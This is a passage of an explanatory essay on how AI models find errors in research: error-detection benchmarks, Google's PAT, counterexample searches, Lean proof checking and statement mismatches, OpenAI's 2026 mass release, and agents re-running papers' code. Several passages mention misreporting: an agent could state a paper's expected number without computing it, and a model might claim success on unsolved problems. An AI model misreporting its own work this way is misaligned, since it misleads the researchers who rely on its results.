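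These rates are uncertain. They count only flags that were clearly wrong, not ambiguous ones. The models that judged the general flags often disagreed with each other, and no human checked their verdicts. Skepthical's mathematics module judged all the mathematical flags, including Skepthical's, which may have made Skepthical's rate look better than it is.

A few false flags can matter a great deal if the user needs an entirely correct list. *SciReview*, a test presented at a machine-learning conference, uses research texts in which experts planted conceptual errors. Each error had to be plausible in context and serious enough to mislead a researcher, and the experts avoided mistakes that anyone could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When a run with any false flags received no credit, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

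By contrast, the same Gemini model had the lowest recall of the three large models in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. The texts and errors were different, so the results are only loosely comparable, but a model that misses more errors can still be the better choice when false flags cause serious problems. No model in *SciReview* found every error in more than one text.

*To Err Is Human* audited published AI papers with a GPT-5-based checker. The checker looked only for objective errors, such as a wrong formula or a faulty step in a derivation, and did not assess novelty or importance. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers, according to a Chinese news article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026). Just over half of the flagged errors were in mathematics or formulas.

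Experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 flags they examined. If that rate holds for the rest, the average paper had about 3.9 real errors among its flags. Most of the errors were minor, but at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, about 31% and 24% of papers respectively had at least one error that might affect how a reader interprets the results. In the separate test with planted errors, the checker missed about 40% of them.

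The difference between 83.2% and o3's 6.1% on SPOT comes partly from a newer model and partly from how flags were counted. Experts in the audit judged each flag on its merits, whereas a flag on SPOT had to match the list. The 99.2% figure means that a flag from this checker barely distinguishes one paper from another until somebody has looked at what the flag is about. It does not mean that nearly all AI research is unsound.

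*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside AI research. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' referees and the others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

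The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated referee of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated referee 48.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they could submit at most five criticisms per paper and so had reason to choose their best. The referees had no limit and averaged nearly nine.

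Most of the models' incorrect criticisms resulted from three weaknesses: a lack of knowledge of the subfield's conventions, poor tracking of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggeration of minor problems. The conventions resemble the unwritten knowledge that Collins and Thorne describe. A method that looks wrong by textbook standards may be normal practice in the subfield.

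Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between two models, compared with only 3% between two humans. Three models will therefore usually give an editor less variety than three referees. But about a quarter of the models' points were ones that no referee had raised.

Ratings of whole reviews are less useful for judging accuracy, because a review can be detailed, varied and polite and still be wrong about the paper. King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, but they also cite two comparisons whose results conflict. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

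### Planted errors and natural errors

*Beyond Imitation* tested a reviewing system built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on both kinds of error. For the planted errors, its researchers had a model map how the claims, evidence and methods supported one another in each of 257 AI conference papers. They then inserted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. The system reviewed each paper four times. When a contradiction involved a main claim, at least one of the four reviews caught it more than 70% of the time.

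The same system did far worse on the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy collected. It named the authors' stated error in 16.1% of the papers, or 26.1% when a similar complaint also counted.

The type of error is only one possible explanation. The withdrawn papers were mainly in mathematics and physics, while the researchers had designed the system for machine-learning conferences. Some of the inserted contradictions may also have been easier to notice than an author's own mistakes because they fit poorly into the text. When people read a sample of 50, they found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences.

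The task may also have mattered. The system had to write a general review, whereas Zhang and Abernethy asked their models directly for critical errors. With o3 as the only judge, o3's success rate on the withdrawn papers was 50.2%, roughly three times the reviewing system's rate under its strict standard. The underlying models were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the task alone. But Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 did better on 13 flawed papers when asked to find errors than when asked for a review.

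For these reasons, the totals of 70.6% and 81.1% are not good estimates of the share of real errors a model would find in an ordinary manuscript. Some natural errors also remain undiscovered, and no test can measure how often models miss them.

### Faulty reasoning and study design

Many serious errors lie in the step from the results to the conclusion. Suppose a study finds that people who sleep longer have better memories, and concludes that sleep improves memory. Its numbers may all be right, but poor health could cause both short sleep and bad memory. To find this error, a checker has to think of an explanation that the paper leaves out.

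Dycke and Gurevych tested whether automated reviewers notice faulty reasoning. According to Xi and colleagues, the pair inserted logical errors into papers, asked a model to review the altered versions, and used a second, smaller model to measure whether the reviews contained more discussion of the work's soundness. The finding is in the title of their 2025 paper, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

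Comparing reviews of the two versions avoids a common weakness of tests with planted errors. If a model criticizes the soundness of every paper, its criticism of the altered version isn't evidence that it found the error, and the comparison would show similar criticism in both reviews. But the measure is indirect, because a review could identify the planted error precisely and omit a different criticism of soundness, leaving the overall emphasis on soundness unchanged. The measure also doesn't show whether the model would have found the error if someone had asked it to look for one. The result is from 2025, and the 62% recall on the conceptual errors in *SciReview* suggests that later models are better at finding errors.

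The highest scores so far come from medicine. A preprint from October 2026 extended a 2008 experiment in which Schroter and colleagues tested how many planted methodological errors *BMJ* referees could find. The referees found 27% of the errors, while the 15 language models in the new study found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* (2026). One of the errors was a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments.

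Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score. The models may have seen the 2008 experiment in their training data, which would make the older papers easier, but the success rate was as high as 99% on newer ones. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), on a Russian science news site, reports the 99% figure. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

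The comparison with humans is less fair than the one between models. The referees didn't know anyone had planted errors, and some may have stopped once they had enough reasons to reject the paper, as the *BMJ* referee quoted earlier did. High recall can also come from raising many flags, so 96% means much more if the share of wrong flags is low.

Even so, differences in motivation alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The result is good evidence that current models can recognise standard faults in clinical trials when they are visible in the manuscript. But these faults are among the best documented in science, because textbooks and reporting guidelines have covered them for decades. A model may do less well with a new laboratory technique whose pitfalls few people have described, just as it did less well with citations in a field it knew less about.

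### What the tests leave out

Outside the medical comparison, these tests contain few errors in study design. Only two of SPOT's 91 errors concern the experimental set-up. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments from their test because such faults usually have no agreed answer to score a review against.

A missing control is particularly hard to check for, since every sentence in the paper can be accurate and the tables can agree with the text. Suppose a laboratory dissolves a compound in alcohol, adds it to cancer cells and reports that the cells died. If nobody tried the alcohol alone, the alcohol could have killed them. A checker would have to know that alcohol can kill cells and notice that the laboratory never tested it alone.

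Researchers could plant such faults by deleting the description of a control from a sound paper, but they would also need to remove every result that depends on that control and then have experts confirm that the remaining evidence no longer supports the conclusion. Whether a design suits the question is often harder to settle, because competent specialists disagree. SPOT includes only errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, which makes the answers more trustworthy but excludes most disputes of this kind.

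These tests contain almost no false data. Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers with unreliable raw data, and SPOT excludes any error that requires outside data or code to detect. The closest examples are SPOT's duplicated images, some of which may have been innocent mistakes. In the other tests, people or models altered the text of papers whose data they assumed to be real. High scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model would notice that an experiment never took place.

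## Checking proofs and derivations

A model has a better chance of verifying a new theorem than any other kind of new claim, because the evidence for the theorem is in the paper. A reader who finds every step of the proof valid has verified the theorem, however surprising it is.

Following a proof is hard, partly because a step that looks valid may conflict with an earlier assumption. Suppose that two nonzero numbers *a* and *b* are equal. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². This is the same as (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Dividing by *a* − *b* leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2*b* = *b* and 2 = 1. The error is dividing by *a* − *b*, which is zero, but to see it a reader has to remember that *a* and *b* are equal. In a research paper, the assumption may be thirty pages back, and authors also leave out steps that they expect a specialist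 to fill in.

A model can read the proof as a referee would and report what looks wrong. It can also rewrite the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that an ordinary program can check the steps. Reading takes less effort and works on any paper, but a formal proof gives much stronger evidence if it proves what the paper claims.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a system (PAT) that specialises in mathematics and computer science. They had considered two simpler designs. The first, a single call to a model, often can't fit all the reasoning that a long proof needs. The second, many separate calls, finds more errors, but they are hard to pick out among the false positives. If each run raises ten flags and has a 10% chance of catching the critical error, ten runs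 produce about 100 flags and catch the error once on average, and about a third of the time all ten miss it.

PAT works in four stages:

1. A model splits the paper into groups of pages on the same theme, such as the theory or the experiments. The groups can overlap and can take in pages from different parts of the paper.
2. It allots computing time to each group, giving more to dense or complicated material.
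3. Other models review each group in depth. They receive the whole paper but concentrate on their own part, so they can still notice when a step breaks an assumption made elsewhere.
4. A last model merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for papers or theorems that the reviewers may have invented.

Google tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, the 2025 collection of acknowledged errors. Each paper had an error in an equation or proof. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT used, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of maps. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, and the paper's main theorem failed too.

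Jayaram and colleagues print these scores next to the 21.1% that SPOT's best model achieved in 2025, which exaggerates the progress. The older figure covers all of SPOT's errors, including duplicated images, and o3 did much better on equations and proofs alone. SPOT's grader also required a close match with the recorded description, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers audited every grade. Google's rule is fairer because people can describe the same mistake in many ways, but scores under the two rules can't be compared.

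The comparison between PAT and the single call is more reliable because it used the same grader for both. But PAT used much more compute. Repeated runs alone roughly doubled o3's recall on SPOT, so part of PAT's advantage may come from extra attempts rather than from how it divides the work. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many false flags an author would have had to read to find the 26 real errors.

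### Trials with conference authors

Google also offered PAT to authors who were about to submit papers to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) in November 2025 and ICML (machine learning) in January 2026. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Only the authors saw the reviews. Some of them answered a survey:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
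|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

More than four in ten STOC authors did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all found it helpful. This is possible because authors know their own proofs well enough to dismiss a mistaken objection in a minute, and finding one real error makes up for many such objections. A referee with the same list would have to work out each objection from scratch.

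The last row is the best evidence here that a model can find errors in new mathematics. The papers were unpublished, nobody had planted the errors, and the people who confirmed them had reason to hope their own proofs were right. One author wrote that PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because machine-learning authors are less rigorous about proofs.

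Authors who had that experience were probably more likely to reply, and there was fewer than one reply for every five submissions. But even if PAT found no serious gap in any of the other papers, the survey would imply serious gaps in nearly 6% of all submissions, assuming each reply was about a different paper.

Authors complained most often that PAT used wrong dates and outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and marked correct proofs as wrong. Google says better search and file handling have dealt with the first two problems. Objections to correct proofs are harder to get rid of. Flags about mathematics were also the least reliable kind in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues.

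### Looking for a counterexample

Checking a counterexample takes a reader much less work than checking a flag such as "this step is not justified", because the reader only has to confirm that the counterexample meets the theorem's assumptions and breaks its conclusion. Suppose a paper claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The claim is true for every *n* from 0 to 39, and a reader may not know how to prove or refute it in general. But *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

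Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search of this kind in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for counterexamples. They then verified the counterexamples and graded them by severity:

| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
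|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the problems were small. For example, a theorem stated for all groups might fail for the group with only one element, which the author never had in mind. Serious problems appeared in 39 of the earlier papers and two of the later ones. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of finding two or fewer among the 137 later papers would be only about 1%, so the rate probably did fall.

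The cause is less clear. Gehrunger thinks that many authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. He also mentions that more papers are now partly written by AI, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. The counts alone can't show whether papers have improved or the check has got worse, but a sample of the later papers checked by specialists or in Lean could.

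Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, did something similar by hand, using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knew. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof misdescribed certain maps, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had spotted the same problem months earlier. The AI also found counterexamples to published theorems.

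Five out of five is encouraging but doesn't establish much, since a checker that was right two times in three would get the same result about one time in eight. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that he doesn't know what the AI missed. He can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 if someone shows him, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

The search for counterexamples also can't expose a bad proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. His own paper may contain such a proof.

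### Repeating a calculation in physics

In theoretical physics, the new claim is often the result of a long calculation. One way to check it is to redo the calculation without looking at the answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do such calculations. They collected 50 problems from specialists who had worked out the answers but not published them. Many were variations on recent papers. One contributor took a black-hole calculation done in five dimensions and asked for the four-dimensional version, which had taken an author of the original work about a day. Each answer was a number or expression too specific to guess.

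GPT-6 Astra, an agent that could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. It got 92% right without internet access. Chandra and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many of the problems rely on published formulas. As far as they know, the answers themselves were not public.

At this level of accuracy, a disagreement between the model and a paper is worth investigating. If 5% of the calculations in a field are wrong and the model gets 2% wrong, the paper will be wrong in about seven out of ten disagreements. A model that can see the paper's answer may work towards it, so it is best to remove the answer before giving the model the problem.

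A disagreement can also mean that the paper and the model used different definitions. Even in a test written by specialists, two of the 50 problems left a convention open, so more than one answer was acceptable. Agreement isn't fully independent evidence when the authors used similar AI tools, as some of the contributors did.

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Researchers choose their assumptions before this work begins, and repeating the calculation can't show whether those assumptions describe the physical world.

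### What a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions and results already proved. It applies the same rules regardless of who wrote a step or how convincing it looks. In the false proof that 2 = 1, Lean would not allow *a* − *b* to be cancelled without a proof that it isn't zero, and no such proof exists.

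An unreliable model can therefore produce a reliable proof, because Lean rejects any mistaken step and the model tries again. The main risk is a gap left on purpose. Writing "sorry" in Lean makes it accept a step without proof, and authors can add assumptions as axioms. A finished proof should contain neither a "sorry" nor an unexpected axiom. Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026, including the one on non-sofic groups, contained no "sorry".

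*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results. Until recently, few mathematicians could have done this for an ordinary paper. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog where the post appeared, suspects that he would not have believed it in 2024.

Formalising a paper can also expose errors in it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that its developers tested on their own work. In a paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and showed that two others, neither of them a main result, were false and could not be repaired.

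Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory, and that he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. The kernel can also have faults, and its developers described one in August 2026. But a fault matters only if a proof relies on it, and the kernel is one small program, which is much easier to examine than thousands of long proofs.

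### Whether Lean proved what the paper claims

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel can't check whether that statement is the one in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

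That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake is worse when it makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a translation can do this by adding a condition, weakening the conclusion, reversing an "if… then", or replacing the claim with a different one that the model can prove. If a paper claims a result for every *n* but the Lean version covers only *n* = 2, Lean will accept the proof and the paper's claim will remain unverified.

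The comparison works best clause by clause. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalising research papers, uses a model to find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, assumption, and "for every" or "there exists" in the printed theorem, as well as the whole conclusion. The model then looks for anything in the Lean statement that has no basis in the paper. *PaperFormalizer* sets each Lean assumption beside the matching phrase in the paper and marks those with no counterpart, so that the author can confirm the match without reading the Lean proof. LeanTrail, the system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), uses an ordinary program to find a few Lean statements that might correspond to each theorem, and uses a model only to judge whether they match.

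These methods again require a judgement that can be wrong, but it is a much smaller task than judging the proof. How much smaller depends on the subject. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The statement of that result in Lean is only nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, a library that experts have already checked. By contrast, stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and an error in any of the definitions could change what the statement means.

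People who aren't fluent in Lean may not trust themselves to do the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI translate 18 open problems into Lean for a mathematics test. The translations passed Epoch AI's initial review, but the group warned that errors could remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

Even when the formal statement matches the paper's, the proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding any proof that Lean accepts and faithfully translating the proof in the paper. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, though an author can still say what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to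 mean.

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the written proof has errors. But other mathematicians may reuse a method from the written proof, and the Lean code doesn't show that the method is sound.

Leonardo de Moura, who helped create Lean, makes a similar distinction. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, quotes him as saying that "mistakes in stating problems are serious" and reports that he is less concerned about differences in the argument. He was responding to Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, which had found mismatches between paper and code in AI-assisted proofs by OpenAI and the company Axiom Math, and in 29 others. The group built HumanLean to produce more readable formal proofs. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it formalised,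 although a system that introduced mismatches in one paper in four would still produce nine papers without any about one time in 13.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups has been the largest test of published mathematics so far. A simple group is one that can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. About 100 mathematicians proved that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Their proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

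Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that put the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were typos, wrong table entries or missing assumptions, but Axiom separately listed 34 more substantial ones. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a problem in a published argument and having to prove the theorem another way. The theorem is true although the published proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026), so a search for counterexamples to it could not have found the error.

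Here too someone has to check the statement, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported in November that Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

That is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then have been false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But a faulty definition that made the list too broad would have made the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would have accepted the proof. A person reading the definitions therefore needs to look mainly for mistakes that make the list too broad.

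### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model about 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If it had wrongly reported success on even 1% of those it failed to solve, the claims about roughly 36 of the 372 problems would be false.

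The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a single sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for new mathematics. Together these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, counting only errors found within four days.

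None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, so they had passed no formal check. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Any reading the manuscripts had before release missed the error. Outsiders can't tell how much reading most of the released manuscripts had, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

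The three withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean protected the other papers, because all three resulted from one mistake. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake anywhere in the release would probably have hit one of those. How Lean works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

Accounts differ slightly on how many papers had formal proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a "complete Lean certificate", while Xena reports that around 45% came with "some Lean code". The difference may just be papers with unfinished code. Both percentages are probably shares of the 722 papers rather than the 372 problems, because Xena counts 290 theorems with code and 42% of the problems would be only 156. 42% of the papers would be 303, slightly more than Xena's 290, perhaps because some related papers share a theorem.

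Neither percentage is the share of papers whose main result Lean has checked. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A certificate can have no gaps and still be for a lesser result. Cole presents these cases as mismatches, but Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems.

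That leaves about 252 theorems for which the code at least states the main result. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared those statements with the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

Some of the papers also depend on each other. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The withdrawals showed how an error can spread from one paper to another. Before relying on such a paper, a reader needs to know whether the formal proof includes proofs of the results it borrows or assumes them.

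OpenAI's later work needs the same care. In December 2026 it released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. A single exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof of one such exception. The manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean did not check this broader claim.

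### Proofs that nobody has read

Some mathematicians object to accepting a theorem on a machine check alone. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. They first made this argument with Alan Perlis in 1979. They see OpenAI's release as "industrial pollution" that uses up human readers' limited attention. Benjamin Friedman objects less strongly in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he won't know they are true until he has studied them himself.

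Much of this argument is about understanding, which a formal proof may not provide. It is weaker as an argument about accuracy. Most mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups have also taken it on authority, because hardly anyone could read its 15,000 pages. The classification went through decades of the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe, and it still contained a wrong proof of one of its main steps.

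Their worry about attention is more convincing for the roughly 400 papers in OpenAI's release that have no Lean code. Someone still has to read those proofs, and the sign error shows that a model's own reading before release was not enough.

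## Re-running a paper's code and data

Unlike a proof, a computed result depends on code and data that the paper only describes. If the authors have shared both, an agent can run the code on the data and check whether it reproduces the published numbers. This is increasingly possible in AI research. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The embrace of open science*, found that the share of papers with both code and data at five leading AI conferences rose from 11% to 64% between 2014 and 2024.

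### How an agent reproduces a result

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the claims that a computation could confirm, with the number printed for each.
2. Obtain the code, the data and any trained models.
3. Rebuild the software environment, which means installing the programming language and its add-on libraries in versions that work with the code.
4. Run the code, first as a small test and then at full scale.
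5. Compare each output with the printed number, within a tolerance fixed in advance.

The first step, dividing the paper into claims to check, can greatly affect the score. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs of an agent on four papers. The agent matched all 158 of the targets it had set itself, but it divided the same paper into different targets in different runs. Suppose the agent lists ten claims and reproduces five, for a score of 50%. If it combined the five successes into a single claim in another run, it would score one in six, or 17%. If it combined the five failures instead, it would score five in six, or 83%.

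Most problems with the second and third steps come from carelessness. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists common mistakes, such as leaving out a file that the code loads, renaming a file without updating the code, or giving a path that exists only on the author's computer. Metacheck checks for these mistakes without AI, so authors can run it before they publish. An agent can often repair a path or install a library, but it can't supply data that the authors didn't share.

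Sometimes authors share code without instructions for running it. *Release-code audit*, a record of one attempted reproduction, examines a repository containing a short description, one other file and three notebooks (documents that mix code with its output). The repository had no list of library versions and no script to run everything in order. The auditor read the code but did not run it, because a faithful run would have required the exact order of the steps and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

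How closely a re-run should match the paper depends on the calculation. If nothing in it is random, the output should match to the last printed digit. In a reproduction of *Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities*, results had to agree within 0.0005, and only one combination of three settings achieved this for the paper's first table. Training a model involves random choices, so its results vary between runs. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for agents, gives 0.841 against a published 0.843 as an example of a match "within noise". That is fair if repeated runs differ by that much, so the agent should measure the variation before deciding what counts as a match.

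An agent that has read the paper also knows the expected number and could report it without calculating it. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent could not complete a target just by claiming success, because the software checked the files for evidence. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes the same precaution on a larger scale, with agents recording the source file for each of 1.92 million figures in their studies.

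### When the agent is at fault

An AI agent that re-runs a paper's code and data is unlikely to match a published figure to three decimal places by accident, but a bad agent can fail to reproduce a good paper. K-Dense, a company that sells AI tools to scientists, argues that reproduction is where AI is "trustworthy almost by definition", but this is roughly right only when the numbers match.

CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, shows how large this effect can be. Agents receive published papers with their code and data, and must answer questions that require running the code. The best agent at first solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% on these papers with the benchmark's own agent software and 78% on the same papers with Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after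 he corrected mistakes in the grading, and he declared the benchmark solved.

An agent's tools matter in biomedicine too. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, O'Connell tested agents on 35 papers in fields such as genomics and imaging. An agent with little more than a command line reproduced none of the results.

An agent's failure rate therefore means little unless we know how often the agent fails on reproducible papers. Suppose 60 of 100 papers are reproducible, and an agent reproduces 80% of those and none of the others. It will reproduce 48 papers and fail on 52. Twelve of the 52 failures, or 23%, will be due to the agent rather than the paper.

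The best way to measure this is to include some papers that people have already reproduced and count how many the agent gets wrong. For a single paper, the log usually helps. An error about a file missing from the repository is evidence about the paper, and anyone can confirm it, whereas running out of time is evidence about the agent or its budget. If the code finished but gave a different number from the paper's, a second agent should try from scratch, and somebody should ask the authors before calling the paper wrong.

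### The audit of ICML's oral papers

In July 2026 a company called SAI published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's ICML, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. The company's co-founders include Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. Tan's university lab has also built an open-source reviewing tool, described in the University of Chicago's *UChicago Researchers Build a Tool to Help Fix Peer Review*.

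SAI's system, SAI Review, downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the text. SAI's business is reviewing research, so the company gains if people conclude that ordinary peer review misses a lot.

Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. 程 reports that 92 papers had at least five checkable claims, and that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. The agents reproduced 40% or fewer of the claims in the other 58, so 程 overstates the result by writing that those papers could not be reproduced. 机器之心 gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of 105 completed runs, so the proportion above 80% is either 8.7% (of 92) or 7.6% (of 105).

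Much of the shortfall came from unfinished experiments. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. The other failures had several causes, including missing files, broken libraries and code that crashed. In some, the code ran but gave a different answer, and only these failures suggest that a published number is wrong. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

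Cost was another obstacle. SAI estimated that re-running these papers in full would cost a median of $8,900 each at Google Cloud's list prices. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and one nearly $2.2 million. By comparison, Skepthical reviewed a paper for less than $3.

The audit's most memorable finding probably didn't require much computing. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the released checkpoint, the file that holds the trained model, showed that it had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. A checker can count trained parameters from the files without training anything. The authors may have uploaded a different version from the one they tested, so the mismatch doesn't prove that they misreported their work. But the released file doesn't support their claim, and readers couldn't have discovered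 this from the manuscript alone.

Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a model used as a judge. The released code included neither the judge model nor any script that could produce the table.

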